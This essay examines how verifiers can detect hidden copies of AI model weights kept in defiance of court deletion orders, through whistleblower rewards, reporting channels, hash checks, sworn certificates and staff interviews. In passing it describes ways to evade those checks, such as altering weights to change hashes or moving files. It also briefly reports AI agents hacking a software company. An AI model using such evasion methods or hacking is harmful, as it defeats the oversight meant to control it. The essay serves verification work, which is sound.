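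A share of the fine is a poor way to pay for reports of hidden copies, because a deletion order may carry no fine. Judges can respond to disobedience with remedies other than fines, and an insider promised 30 per cent of the fine would then receive nothing. At the other extreme, if a company paid the *AI Kill Switch Act*'s maximum of $20 million a day for 30 days, even a 10 per cent award would be $60 million.

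The Justice Department recently began offering something closer to a fixed sum. Crowell & Moring's *New Developments In DOJ Whistleblower Policies And HHS Disclosures* (2026) describes a three-year pilot, announced in October, that pays $10,000 to $30,000 for a tip that leads to criminal charges. Informants are paid around when the charges become public, instead of years later when the case ends, and they can still claim a larger award from another scheme. The pilot is limited for now to fraud in health care and certain government benefit programmes, and the department may decline to pay.

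An early payment of $30,000 might persuade a hospital clerk. Ruth has much more to lose. On the figures used earlier, dismissal would cost her $375,000 in salary and $2 million in shares. Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance of retaliation, in line with Beri and Baker's cases, and that half of all retaliation takes the form of dismissal. Her chance of being dismissed is then 30 per cent. Her expected gain from reporting is

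chance of confirmation × award − chance of dismissal × (lost salary + lost shares).

The second part comes to 0.3 × $2,375,000 = $712,500. If there is a 50 per cent chance that the verifier confirms her report, she needs an award of at least $712,500 ÷ 0.5 = $1,425,000 to break even. Other awards give these results:

| Award | 20% chance of confirmation | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
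| $30,000 | −$706,500 | −$697,500 | −$688,500 |
| $1 million | −$512,500 | −$212,500 | +$87,500 |
| $3 million | −$112,500 | +$787,500 | +$1,687,500 |
| $5 million | +$287,500 | +$1,787,500 | +$3,287,500 |

A $30,000 award makes almost no difference to the insider. The effect of a $3 million award depends on how likely the verifier is to find the copy before someone moves it. Raising the chance of confirmation from 20 to 50 per cent helps her as much as making the award two and a half times as large, and may cost less, since it mostly requires inspectors who can search the same day.

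The calculation is rough. It leaves out what Ruth might win by suing her employer, which would lower the award she needs. It also leaves out lasting damage to her career, any fall in the value of her shares if the company is caught, and the tax on the award, all of which would raise it. A contractor with no shares might report for far less. Ruth may also be willing to lose some money to do what she thinks is right, as many whistleblowers evidently were, and the award would then only have to cover the rest of her loss.

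A fixed award of about $3 million would therefore be reasonable for an engineer in Ruth's position. Givati's work suggests paying more when the informant loses more by reporting and when the wrongdoer stands to gain more from breaking the law. On that basis, a verifier could set a higher award for a more capable model. It should announce the sum when the court issues the order, so that employees know what they would receive.

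The reward needs funding even when there is no fine. A court could require the developer to deposit $3 million on the day of the deletion order. The court would return the money after, say, five years if nobody had made a valid claim. Even if the deposit earned nothing and the company could have made 5 per cent elsewhere, this would cost it only $150,000 a year. The informant would still be paid if the company went bankrupt, whereas under the chip bill she would get a share only of what the government managed to collect.

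A deposit would also prevent one kind of collusion. Beri and Baker point out that an award should be smaller than the penalty, because otherwise the wrongdoer and the informant could break the law together, pay the penalty, collect the award and split the difference. With a $3 million award and no fine, they could split the whole $3 million. The advantage of Szilard's idea that the accused should pay is that a company has nothing to gain from such a plan if the award comes out of its own deposit.

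Member states could make similar deposits with a treaty body, so that it would not have to collect the money from a government it had just accused. But Portnoy's doubts about delivering a reward in a hostile country would still apply. An informant who stayed in her country could hardly spend $3 million without attracting attention, so the treaty body might have to hold the money abroad until she could leave.

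### Copies planted for the reward

Reward schemes usually guard against false reports by paying only after someone else has confirmed them. The SEC and the chip bill, for example, pay nothing until there is a penalty. This works well against an informant who invents a hidden copy, because inspectors search and find no files.

Paying for reports of hidden copies works badly when someone creates a copy in order to report it. An engineer with access to the weights could save them to a forgotten server before the deletion, wait for the company to swear to its list of copies, and then report the server for the reward. Inspectors would find a complete model with the right checksums. The report would be accurate, and the company's list would be wrong. The French authorities in Hanoi had a similar problem in 1902, when they paid a bounty for rat tails and discovered that people were breeding rats.

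An informant could plant a copy of the AI and then report it for the reward, a fraud that is easier to stage than most. Faking a chip-smuggling case would require chips, a buyer and a shipment, while planting a copy takes minutes and costs almost nothing. It also creates the danger the deletion order was meant to remove, because the informant may keep a second copy.

An informant could plant a copy to claim the award, so the verifier has to establish who made the copy as well as whether it exists. Access logs may show who made it, and two-party approval would force a dishonest informant to recruit an accomplice or get around the rule. An informant who swore to a false account would also risk prison for perjury. The award should be payable only if there is good evidence that someone other than the informant made the copy or knowingly kept it.

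The drawback is that an honest informant may be unable to prove her innocence. Ruth's manager, for instance, could accuse her of planting the files. If investigators cannot tell who is right, the scheme could reimburse her for lost salary and legal costs and withhold the rest of the reward. Someone who had planted files would make little or no profit, and Ruth would at least not be ruined. Rotblat's suggestion of paying only expenses suits this case better than it suits reporting in general.

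### Waiting for a larger award

An award based on a daily fine gives informants a reason to delay. If the fine is $20 million a day and the informant's share is 10 per cent, her award grows by $2 million every day. Waiting is risky, because someone else may report first or the manager may move the files. But if that risk is 2 per cent a day, she maximises her expected award by waiting about 50 days. During that time, anyone who knows where the copy is could run it or pass it on.

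The SEC can reduce an award if the informant delayed unreasonably, and the chip bill requires the Secretary to consider timeliness. Under both rules, officials must work out when the informant first knew. A fixed sum is simpler because it does not grow if the informant waits.

Even a fixed sum can tempt someone to wait until the violation has happened. Suppose one of Ruth's colleagues had noticed in October, before the company swore to its list, that the draft omitted a backup. She would have earned nothing by telling the company so that the list was corrected, but could have claimed $3 million by saying nothing until November. A verifier could reduce this temptation by paying a smaller sum, perhaps $50,000, to anyone who corrects the list before the deadline, and by refusing the full award to anyone shown to have known of an omission and let it stand.

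When several people know about a copy, the verifier can use each person's fear that another will report it first. American prosecutors have long spared the first member of a price-fixing cartel to confess, which gives every member a reason to hurry. Paying the whole $3 million to the first informant would have a similar effect on three engineers who knew about a copy. The chip bill splits the reward for a joint report equally, which also gives each of them a reason to report alone. Paying only the first informant is less fair to a colleague who was planning to report the next day, and a verifier might want to pay her something if she has new information.

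### Informants who made the copy

The person who made a hidden copy knows more about it than anyone else and may be the only witness. Excluding these people from a reward scheme would leave many dormant copies undiscovered, but generous rewards would pay them for breaking the law.

Some American programs reward informants who took part in the wrongdoing. Bradley Birkenfeld, a banker at UBS, helped rich Americans hide money from the tax authorities and later exposed the practice. He went to prison for his part in it, and in 2012 the Internal Revenue Service paid him $104 million. Other programs are stricter. Under the False Claims Act, a judge can reduce the share of an informant who planned and initiated the fraud, and an informant convicted of taking part receives nothing. When the SEC calculates a reward, it leaves out penalties that result mainly from conduct the informant directed, planned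 or initiated. Companies accused of using unlicensed software complain that the informant BSA rewards is sometimes the IT manager who installed it.

If someone copied the weights on her own initiative, the verifier could offer her immunity from prosecution but no award, provided that she surrenders every copy and names everyone who received one. Immunity is valuable to a person who faces prison, and it gives nobody a reason to make a copy. Someone who copied the weights because a manager told her to could receive the full award if she reported promptly. Ruth made the undeclared backup as part of her job, so she would qualify if her instructions are still on record.

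## Receiving and checking a report

Ruth has found an undeclared backup and wants to report it. Her choice of recipient affects how quickly inspectors can search the account and how many of her colleagues hear about the report before the search. She could use her employer's hotline, a regulator's online form or an office that the verifier runs. She could also ask an independent group for advice first.

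### Company hotlines

In October 2024 OpenAI became the first leading AI developer to publish its internal whistleblowing policy. It replaced the three-page original with a thirteen-page version in January 2026. The *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) lets staff report misconduct to a manager, to the legal or compliance teams, or anonymously through the Integrity Line. OpenAI aims to acknowledge a report within two business days and normally gives an update within 30 days. An investigator collects documents, interviews those involved and discusses the outcome with a manager. The company warns that it may not be able to investigate a vague report. Staff can go to an outside authority at any time without telling OpenAI.

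This procedure suits a complaint about bullying or expenses better than a report of a hidden copy. Ruth's manager is one of the people involved, and an interview would warn him that someone had found the backup.

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports people inside AI companies, reviewed the new policy in *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026). AIWI calls the policy the most comprehensive from any frontier developer, but finds no route for appeals and no separate process for reports about senior leaders. The lack of a separate process matters if an executive ordered the copy.

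Anthropic published a narrower policy in December 2025. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) explains that it covers suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's own safety rules. Staff can use a private device to report through an outside platform. Disobeying a deletion order might not break those rules, so an engineer in Ruth's position could be unsure whether the whistleblowing policy applied to her. As of late January 2026, xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had not yet published their whistleblowing policies.

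A published policy shows who is supposed to receive reports. AI companies repeatedly named their legal and human resources departments in survey answers collected in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025). Company lawyers have a duty to the company and need not pass a report to the government.

Policies do not show what happens to the reports. When AIWI began a campaign for more openness in 2025, no major AI company published figures on outcomes, according to AIWI's *Call on AI Companies*. Many of the employees AIWI interviewed did not know, understand or trust their company's reporting system. The Information reported that one company, which it did not name, responded to the campaign with a cease-and-desist letter.

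AIWI also cites figures showing that three-quarters of SEC award recipients had first raised the problem inside their organisation, and that internal whistleblowers accounted for over 90 per cent of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. The second figure does not prove that internal reports are more dangerous, because if most people report internally, most retaliation cases will involve internal reports anyway. When the report is about a hidden copy of the AI, a better reason to report externally first is that an internal report could alert whoever is hiding it.

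### Regulators and advisers

The AI Office, which enforces parts of the EU's AI Act, opened a reporting tool at the end of November 2025. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) lists employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies among those who can use it. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* accepts anonymous reports in any EU language, with supporting documents, and gives each reporter a secure inbox so that investigators can ask further questions without learning who the person is. A separate form, the European Commission's *AI Act Complaints Tool*, requires a name and contact details.

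Ruth's colleague in Dublin could use the whistleblower tool to report a breach of the AI Act. An American court's deletion order is not part of that act, so Ruth would do better to contact whoever supervises the order.

Ruth may first want to know whether she has found a violation. AIWI's Third Opinion service lets insiders anonymously ask independent experts questions without revealing confidential information. Without naming her employer or the model, she could ask whether courts ever let a company keep one copy for investigators. AIWI can also put her in touch with a lawyer who works for free. Neither the experts nor the lawyer can search the account, and someone may move the files while she waits for an answer.

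### Visits to the verifier's office

An online form is not private if the computer or room where someone fills it in is being monitored. Baker and colleagues point out that standard tools for private communication, such as the Tor network, do not protect against cameras or a back door in the computer. They propose that the developer regularly send relevant staff to a nearby building that the verifier has physically secured. All visits would last the same amount of time, so that nobody could identify a whistleblower by the length of her visit.

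If each visit takes half an hour, Ruth could describe the backup in ten minutes and spend the other twenty on the routine questions that everyone answers. Her manager would know she had gone, but he would have gone too.

Compulsory visits would also make contact with outsiders less suspicious, because the developer itself would have sent the employee to the verifier's office. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, two of whom had helped to investigate how its AI agents hacked the software company Hugging Face. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), one of them, Mikita Balesni, wrote that OpenAI had told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. OpenAI denies that it punished the three for this and says they broke clear policies on sensitive information.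 The researchers said the dismissals had made former colleagues more afraid to speak.

The visits have practical drawbacks. If they take place every 90 days, someone who finds a copy on a random day waits an average of 45 days to report it, so the verifier needs a separate channel for urgent reports. The company might also leave the contractor who handles its backups out of the visits.

Equal visits also cannot hide what Ruth said, because her manager will suspect her as soon as inspectors ask about the account. The verifier could protect her by auditing all the company's old backup accounts, perhaps forty of them, and presenting the audit as routine. That takes longer than opening one account, but the manager could not tell which account had prompted the audit.

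### Testing the channel

A developer or government might block reports without anyone noticing. Portnoy proposed that the authority send test letters to its own public address from various parts of each country. If letters vanished or arrived opened, the authority would treat this as evidence of violations.

A fairly small number of letters is enough to detect widespread blocking. If a government stops one letter in ten at random, the chance that 30 test letters all arrive is

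0.9³⁰ ≈ 4 per cent.

Thirty test reports delivered in a row are therefore good evidence that the government is stopping fewer than a tenth of reports. But a censor who can recognise the tests will let them through and stop the real reports, so the tests have to look like real reports and come from the places where real ones would start.

A verifier could test a company hotline by asking a few employees to submit, from their desks, realistic but made-up reports of a hidden copy of the AI. It could then check whether each report reached the compliance team, how long that took, and whether the company passed it on. The verifier should keep a sealed list of the tests so that its own inspectors do not search for the made-up copies. These tests would not show whether a frightened employee would be willing to send a real report.

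### Four checks

Portnoy complained that earlier advocates had noticed the danger of false reports but had not solved it. A verifier who receives a report of a hidden copy can make four checks, starting with those that are quickest and least likely to alert the developer.

1. Did the person have access to what they describe?
2. Is the claim specific enough to test?
3. Do records or other witnesses agree?
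4. Can inspectors find the copy?

Ruth passes the first check because she manages the account. The verifier should confirm this without naming her to the company, for instance by requesting the access records of all storage staff. If she had reported anonymously, the verifier could ask her through a secure inbox for details that only a user of the account would know, such as the names of nearby folders.

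Her claim is also specific, thanks to the account name and the checksums. A report that "the company kept a copy somewhere" gives inspectors nowhere to look. Inspectors should ask the insider for more detail before rejecting such a report, because someone who overheard a conversation may know something useful without realising that it matters.

The best records for the third check are those the developer cannot edit. A cloud company's bills might show that somebody has paid to store 1.3 terabytes since the spring. Another engineer might remember setting up the backup. But a colleague who heard about the backup only from Ruth adds no evidence to her account.

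Portnoy would have given each report to a rival power, which would compare it with its own satellite photographs and intelligence. If the report still looked serious, the rival would ask the accused government for an explanation and, if necessary, an on-site inspection. Asking for an explanation first would be a mistake if the report concerned a hidden copy of an AI, because the developer could move the copy while drafting its reply. Inspectors should have the cloud company freeze the account before they tell the developer anything.

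*Article X* of the draft superintelligence treaty has a similar weakness. A majority of the treaty's executive council would have to approve an inspection, and the host country would then have 24 hours to grant access. In the meantime, officials could watch the site and inspect people and vehicles leaving it. These checks are a reasonable way to stop someone from removing thousands of chips, but a network connection that carries a gigabyte per second could send Ruth's 1.3 terabytes abroad in about 22 minutes.

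### Matching a file to the model

Inspectors can use a cryptographic hash to check whether the files they find are the weights that the court ordered the company to delete. A cryptographic hash is a type of checksum designed so that nobody can feasibly produce two different files with the same value. SHA-256, a common standard, turns a file of any size into one of 2²⁵⁶ (about 10⁷⁷) possible values, usually written as 64 characters. Changing one bit of the file gives a completely different value.

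Before the deletion, the verifier has to compute the hash of each file of weights and store the values securely. It should do this itself, on files that it has seen the working model load, because a dishonest developer could supply the hash of something else. When inspectors later find a suspicious file, they compute its hash and compare it with the stored values.

If the hashes match, the file is an exact copy, since the chance of a coincidental match is negligible. The match does not show who put the file there, so the people running a reward scheme also have to investigate whether the informant planted it.

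If the hashes differ, the file may still be the model. Ruth's manager could change one of the model's roughly 650 billion weights, which would give the file a new hash without noticeably affecting how the model runs. Ordinary engineering work also changes the hash, such as compressing the weights from 16 bits to 8, training the model for another hour or dividing it into files of a different size.

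The verifier can catch many altered copies by keeping a secret sample of the original. Before the deletion, it could record 10,000 of the model's numbers and their positions, which is far too few for anyone to run the model. The numbers at those positions in a compressed copy would almost match the sample once inspectors adjusted for the change of scale, while those in an unrelated model would bear no relation to it.

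A skilled engineer could defeat this test by rearranging the model's internal units, which moves the numbers without changing the model's behaviour. Inspectors would then have to run the suspect model on stored prompts and compare its next-word probabilities with those they had recorded from the original. Close agreement across thousands of prompts would be strong evidence of a copy, but weaker if the company also owned a model it had trained to imitate the deleted one.

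An extensively retrained copy might resemble the original only slightly. The court should state in the deletion order whether such a copy still counts as the same model, because that is a legal question. If the file is encrypted, none of these comparisons will work until somebody provides the key.

### Keeping the disclosure small

If staff could upload whatever they liked through the reporting channel, a spy could use it to steal the model's weights and claim to be a whistleblower. Ruth doesn't need to send the files, because the 64-character hash identifies them, and nobody can reconstruct the weights from the hash. The verifier could therefore limit each message to a megabyte, so that sending the whole model would take 1.3 million messages.

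Ruth can prove, without sending the files, that she can read them. Before the deletion, the verifier would choose 100 random phrases, compute the hash of each phrase followed by the weights, and keep the phrases and results secret. When Ruth made her report, the verifier would send her an unused phrase. She would compute the hash of that phrase followed by the files and send back the result, which she could not get right without all of the data. Reading 1.3 terabytes would leave a trace in the company's logs, so if inspectors can freeze the account at once, they should skip this step.

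A size limit protects the weights but not every secret, since an employee can describe a valuable training method in a page. Baker and colleagues suggest that the developer and the verifier agree in advance on what staff may disclose and what the verifier may ask. Employees could describe a violation and tell inspectors what to look at, but could not transfer models, data or code outside a protected system. If an inspector pressed employees for trade secrets, they could tell the developer.

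Baker and colleagues also describe a way for employees to check the developer's declarations without the verifier seeing them. The developer puts the declarations on a personal computer in a secure room. An employee reads the parts that relate to her work, while representatives of both sides supervise from where they cannot see the screen. The verifier receives only a hash of the declarations, which it uses to check that the developer has made the same claims elsewhere. Ruth could have read the list of backups in such a room before she opened the old account, and might have noticed that one was missing.

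### False reports and anonymous ones

Some reports will be wrong. An engineer may report a copy that a court allowed the company to keep, or mistake an older model for the deleted one. An employee with a grudge may make up a claim about a hidden copy, and so may a competitor who wants inspectors to disrupt a rival. Portnoy warned that a government planning to cheat might also flood the system with false reports, and Rotblat added that its aim could be to discredit reporting altogether.

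*Article X* would be vulnerable to planted false reports, because it allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country. Suppose a government planted 180 convincing false reports among 20 genuine ones. If the agency could not tell them apart and chose 20 at random, it would investigate only two genuine reports on average.

Portnoy found some encouragement in the European Commission of Human Rights, which screened individuals' complaints against their governments. It had received over 4,600 applications since 1953. It rejected about 4,400 without asking the government to comment, and about 150 more after hearing from the government. It combined many of the rest because they raised the same issue, and sent only about 18 cases on to a court or a committee of ministers, roughly one for every 250 applications. (Portnoy's smaller figures do not add up exactly.)

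These figures show that a small body can screen thousands of complaints without causing a crisis each time, though the other applications were not necessarily false. For example, the Commission had to reject people who had not first tried their national courts, however badly their governments had treated them. A verifier that rejected reports for procedural reasons could easily miss a real copy.

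Rotblat thought communities could learn to live with false reports, as they had with hoax bomb threats. His rule that the authority should disregard anonymous reports would save work. A person who gives her name can answer questions and risks a penalty if she lies. In 1993 investigators usually had no way to reply to an anonymous letter.

They can now reply through a secure inbox like the AI Office's, which removes one of the main reasons for the rule. The verifier can test Ruth's account name and hashes just as easily if she doesn't sign the report. It also has little reason to ignore her, since searching one account takes little effort compared with the harm a hidden model could do. The verifier should therefore accept anonymous reports, but send inspectors only if a report includes a detail it can check. If a report rests entirely on someone's word, such as a claim to have overheard an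 order, the verifier should give it much less weight when it is unsigned.

### Curveball

Knowing an informant's name does not prevent serious mistakes. Rafid Ahmed Alwan al-Janabi, an Iraqi chemical engineer, arrived in Germany in 1999 and applied for asylum. He told German intelligence that Iraq was making biological weapons in laboratories mounted on trucks. The Germans passed his claims to the United States, where his code name was Curveball. In February 2003 Secretary of State Colin Powell cited them before the UN Security Council to argue that Iraq had such weapons. After the invasion, investigators found no mobile weapons laboratories. In 2011 Janabi admitted making the story up and said he had wanted to bring down Saddam Hussein.

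He would have done well on a superficial version of the first two checks, because he was an engineer who had worked for the organisation he described, and he supplied plenty of technical detail. But Iraqi records later showed that he had lost his job in 1995, at about the time he claimed to have started work on the trucks. A verifier has to establish that an informant had access on the relevant dates.

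The third check went wrong because American officials thought other sources supported Janabi. One of those sources was a defector whom the Defense Intelligence Agency had already labelled a fabricator, but analysts kept using his information because the warning had not reached them. German officials also did not let American intelligence officers question Janabi before the war, so most people who relied on him were reading summaries of translated interviews.

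Good physical evidence also contradicted him. He said the trucks drove in and out of a particular building, but satellite images showed a wall across their route. Analysts suggested Iraq had built the wall to deceive them. UN inspectors visited the site days after Powell's speech, the month before the war began. They saw the wall and found no sign of biological weapons.

The same thing could happen with a hidden copy. If Ruth named an account and inspectors found it empty, they might conclude that the company had moved the files, but they would also find it empty if she had lied. Inspectors should decide before the search which results would count against the report, so that they cannot explain away every failure afterwards.

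### What one report is worth

Suppose a verifier thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that a developer kept a hidden copy. If there is a copy, the chance that someone reports it is 40 per cent. If there is none, the chance of a false report is 2 per cent. After one report, the probability that a copy exists is

(0.05 × 0.40) ÷ (0.05 × 0.40 + 0.95 × 0.02) = 0.020 ÷ 0.039 ≈ 51 per cent.

The report is 20 times more likely if there is a copy than if there isn't, but the odds that a copy exists are still only about even because the verifier initially thought one unlikely. The table shows the calculation for 1,000 deletion orders, where 90 per cent of true reports and 20 per cent of false ones pass the first three checks, and inspectors find 80 per cent of the copies they search for.

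| Stage | Cases with a copy | Cases without one | Chance of a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any report | 50 | 950 | 5% |
| Someone reports a copy | 20 | 19 | 51% |
| The report passes the first three checks | 18 | 3.8 | 83% |
| Inspectors then search and find nothing | 3.6 | 3.8 | 49% |

All of these rates are guesses. If hoaxes raised the rate of false reports to 10 per cent, a single report would leave the probability at only 17 per cent.

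A second report that is independent of the first and equally reliable raises the probability from 51 to about 95 per cent. If the second person is only repeating what the first one said, the probability stays at 51 per cent, even if both people are sincere.

The last row of the table depends on how good the search is. If inspectors would have found 99 per cent of copies, an unsuccessful search after a credible report would reduce the probability to about 5 per cent, and the verifier could reasonably close the case. If they would have found only 80 per cent, the verifier should keep the case open and question the people who could have moved the files.

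## Taking sworn statements and questioning staff

Without waiting for someone like Ruth to come forward, a verifier can require the developer's officers to sign a statement that they obeyed the deletion order, and it can question the people who did the deleting. Both methods reach employees who would never have volunteered information, but some of them will be willing to lie, and their answers will often be the same as an honest engineer's.

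### Who signs a certificate of deletion

A certificate of deletion is a signed statement that someone has destroyed specified data or models. In the United States, the signer can declare it true "under penalty of perjury", which has the same legal force as an oath and needs no notary. Lying in such a declaration is a federal crime punishable by up to five years in prison.

The signer is usually a senior executive who did none of the work. When Ruth's employer swore to its list in November, its chief executive probably relied on the head of infrastructure, who relied on Ruth's manager, who relied on a script that reported each server as wiped. A signer commits perjury only if she states something she does not believe, so if the chief executive honestly repeated what her staff told her, she did not commit perjury, even though the list was wrong. A manager who wanted to keep a copy could do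 so without telling her.

The chief executive's signature therefore adds little. Suppose a verifier thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of a hidden copy. If a copy exists, there is a 30 per cent chance that the chief executive knows about it, and if she knows, a 40 per cent chance that fear of prison stops her from signing. A company with a hidden copy would then fail to produce a certificate 0.3 × 0.4 = 12 per cent of the time. If honest companies always sign, a company with a hidden copy is 0.88 times as likely to produce a certificate as an honest one, and a signed certificate lowers the verifier's estimate from 10 per cent to 8.9 per cent.

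The verifier can do somewhat better by collecting sworn statements from the storage engineers, backup contractors and others who could have copied the weights. Each would list the machines they wiped, when they wiped them, and any other copy they have ever known of. If one of these people knows about the hidden copy in 80 per cent of cases, and the risk of prison again deters 40 per cent from lying, the estimated chance that a hidden copy exists falls to about 7 per cent.

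Individual statements can also help the verifier decide whom to interview first, because an engineer who would never contact an inspector may still refuse to sign a false statement. If a copy of the AI turns up later, prosecutors can try to prove that a named person signed a specific false statement, which may be easier than proving who made the copy.

### The Federal Trade Commission's deletion orders

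Since 2019, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, has required companies to delete AI models. Its order against Everalbum is an example of what a company has to swear to. Everalbum ran a photo-storage app called Ever and trained face-recognition software on its users' pictures. The FTC alleged that the company had misled users about this and had kept the photos of people who closed their accounts.

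The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* gave Everalbum 90 days to destroy any models or algorithms it had developed "in whole or in part" with biometric information from Ever's users. The company then had to give the FTC a written statement, "sworn under penalty of perjury, confirming such deletion or destruction". The FTC made the order final in May 2021.

Before Everalbum's signer could swear that no affected model remained, someone had to work out which models the company had trained on the photos, including any that engineers had built from an earlier model trained on them. An order to delete a single named model avoids most of this work, unless it also covers models derived from that one.

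Everalbum could keep material that a court or government agency needed, but its sworn statement had to describe what it kept and name the legal reason. Within 30 days after that reason ended, it had to swear that it had deleted the kept material too. A similar rule would have let Ruth compare the backup account with the exceptions in the company's statement.

The order does not specify which officer must sign, or require the first statement to explain how the company searched. But the FTC can demand further sworn reports and records, due within ten days. Everalbum also had to keep a record of everyone who worked on any aspect of the order, with their job title, dates of service and, if they had left, the reason. An investigator could use that record as a list of witnesses.

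*The Deletion Remedy* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) traces these orders from the FTC's case against Cambridge Analytica in 2019 through WW International (formerly Weight Watchers), Edmodo and Rite Aid to two data brokers, Mobilewalla and Gravy Analytics, in January 2025. The wording varied, and the camera maker Ring had to delete affected models "unless such deletion is technically infeasible", an exception that would be dangerous in a shutdown order. Wilf-Townsend mainly objects that a company can lose a whole model because of a tiny amount of unlawful data. Staff who think an order is disproportionate in this way may be more tempted to keep a copy.

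The FTC has since become less keen on deletion. In December 2025 it set aside an order against the AI company Rytr, partly because the order "unduly burdens" innovation, according to Skadden's *The FTC Enters New Chapter In Its Approach To Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*, Hughes and Whitford (2026) quote Commissioner Mark Meador, who said in March that people see deletion as one of "the more extreme measures". The commission still orders companies to delete ordinary data. In June 2026 it ordered an education technology company to delete unnecessary data after a breach that exposed the data of 10.1 million students, according to Mealey's *FTC Orders Education Tech Company To Strengthen Security After Student Data Breach* (2026).

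On the day Meador spoke, the FTC announced a settlement with the dating site OkCupid, which had given user photos to the face-recognition company Clarifai in 2014. The settlement did not require deletion, but Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026) reports that Clarifai certified to the FTC on April 7 that it had deleted the data, 3 million photos in all. Nine days later, Clarifai told a congresswoman's office that it had also deleted any models trained on the photos. It did not respond when Reuters asked how many models there had been or how long it had used them.

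The FTC had not accused Clarifai of wrongdoing, and there is no evidence that either statement was false. But the second one would have given an inspector very little to check. If Clarifai had named five models, for example, the inspector could have asked its engineers when they deleted each one and where the backups were.

### Cambridge Analytica's assurances

Facebook learned that unsworn certificates can be worth little. In 2014 Aleksandr Kogan, an academic at the University of Cambridge, built a Facebook personality quiz and passed the results to the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. According to the FTC's complaint (2019), Facebook was about to stop apps from collecting data on users' friends but gave existing apps another year. Kogan was an appealing partner because his app was one of them. It collected data from 250,000 to 270,000 people who used it and another 50 to 65 million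 who did not, according to Byte Back's *FTC Issues Opinion and Order Against Cambridge Analytica for Deceiving Facebook Users* (2019).

When Facebook learned of the transfer in 2015, it removed the app and demanded that Kogan and everyone he had given the data to certify its destruction. Grewal (2018), one of Facebook's senior lawyers, wrote in *Suspending Cambridge Analytica and SCL Group From Facebook* that Kogan, Cambridge Analytica and Christopher Wylie, a former employee of the firm, all certified that the data had been destroyed.

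In March 2018 Wylie went public in *The Observer* and *The New York Times*. He said that Facebook had written to ask him only to tick a box on a form and post it back, and that nobody had checked whether he had deleted anything. Wylie had left the firm in 2014, so he had no first-hand knowledge of what was on its servers later. Another former employee told *The New York Times* that he had recently seen hundreds of gigabytes of the data there. Grewal wrote that Facebook suspended all three parties because of reports that they had not deleted everything.

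Britain's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), then searched the firm's premises. The ICO and its contractors examined 42 laptops and computers, 31 servers and 700 terabytes of data. In its final letter to Parliament, the ICO (2020) reported finding excerpts of what appeared to be Kogan's data among the firm's materials. It also found data on other servers and in private Gmail accounts, and evidence that people had shared it with staff at two universities. Near its end, the firm drew up plans to move its data abroad to avoid the regulator.

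The ICO's letter shows that the data had spread well beyond the three parties who signed certificates. It does not establish that the firm kept the complete set, and the ICO could not always tell whether the data it found came from Kogan's app. Facebook had relied largely on Kogan to say who had received the data, so its certificates covered only the recipients it knew about.

Several senior figures refused to be interviewed. The ICO also had to prosecute the firm's parent company, SCL Elections, which was fined £18,000 for ignoring an order to answer an American professor's request for his own data. The ICO then required the people it had contacted to certify that they had deleted the data they held, though it had seen only some of the places where they kept it.

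### How to question staff

The lawyer who drafts a certificate can leave out whatever the signer would prefer not to mention, but an interviewer can ask about it. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call interviews and whistleblower programmes "likely to be effective" and say they have strong precedent. They add that both can test many kinds of claim, from how a company develops its models to how many chips a factory makes, whereas most of the technical methods they survey need years of research before they can be used.

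Baker and colleagues worry that accomplices may lie well, which matters most when only one loyal person knows about a hidden copy. Interviews are more promising when several people took part in a deletion, because they must either tell the truth or agree on a detailed false story.

For this reason the verifier should question people separately and, if possible, on the same day. Aldert Vrij and colleagues tested separate questioning in *Outsmarting the Liars* (2009). Some pairs of participants had lunch together in a restaurant, while others only prepared a story that they had. Interviewers then questioned each person alone. The liars' answers matched on questions they had expected, but not on unexpected ones about where things were in the room. The researchers could correctly classify up to 80 per cent of pairs as truthful or lying by comparing the two people's answers and sketches.

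An inspector could ask the team that wiped Ruth's servers which drive failed, who was in the room and what they did when the script stopped. People who were there should agree on most of this but will not agree on all of it, especially months later. An inspector should be more suspicious of four identical accounts than of four that differ on the time of day.

The inspector should also hold back what the records show until the employee has given her own account. Maria Hartwig and colleagues tested this with Swedish police trainees in a 2006 experiment where some mock suspects had stolen a wallet. Trainees who had learned when to reveal their evidence judged 85 per cent of suspects correctly, compared with 56 per cent for those without the training. If a cloud bill shows a large transfer on March 3, the inspector can first ask Ruth's manager which transfers he approved that spring. He then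 has to decide whether to mention it without knowing that the inspector has the bill. He may also have forgotten the transfer, so if he leaves it out, the inspector should ask another question before treating the omission as a lie.

Both experiments used volunteers who risked very little. A manager who faces prison has more reason to prepare his answers and may have a lawyer to help him.

The interview should take place away from the developer's offices, with no colleague or company recording device in the room. The Everalbum order let people bring a lawyer, which is fair. But if the company chooses and pays for that lawyer, an employee may assume her manager will hear whatever she says. A court could require the company to fund lawyers chosen by the employees.

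The list of questions that both sides agree on in advance can be short. To investigate a hidden copy, the verifier needs to ask where the weights were, who could read them, who deleted them and whether anyone kept a copy. It has little need to ask how the model works, so the developer cannot reasonably cite trade secrets to keep its staff from being questioned.

Everalbum had to let the FTC interview anyone connected with the company who agreed, but the people with the most to hide are the least likely to agree. The FTC kept its separate legal power to compel testimony. Even then, witnesses in the United States can refuse to incriminate themselves, so a verifier who wants to hear from the person who made the copy may need a prosecutor to offer immunity.

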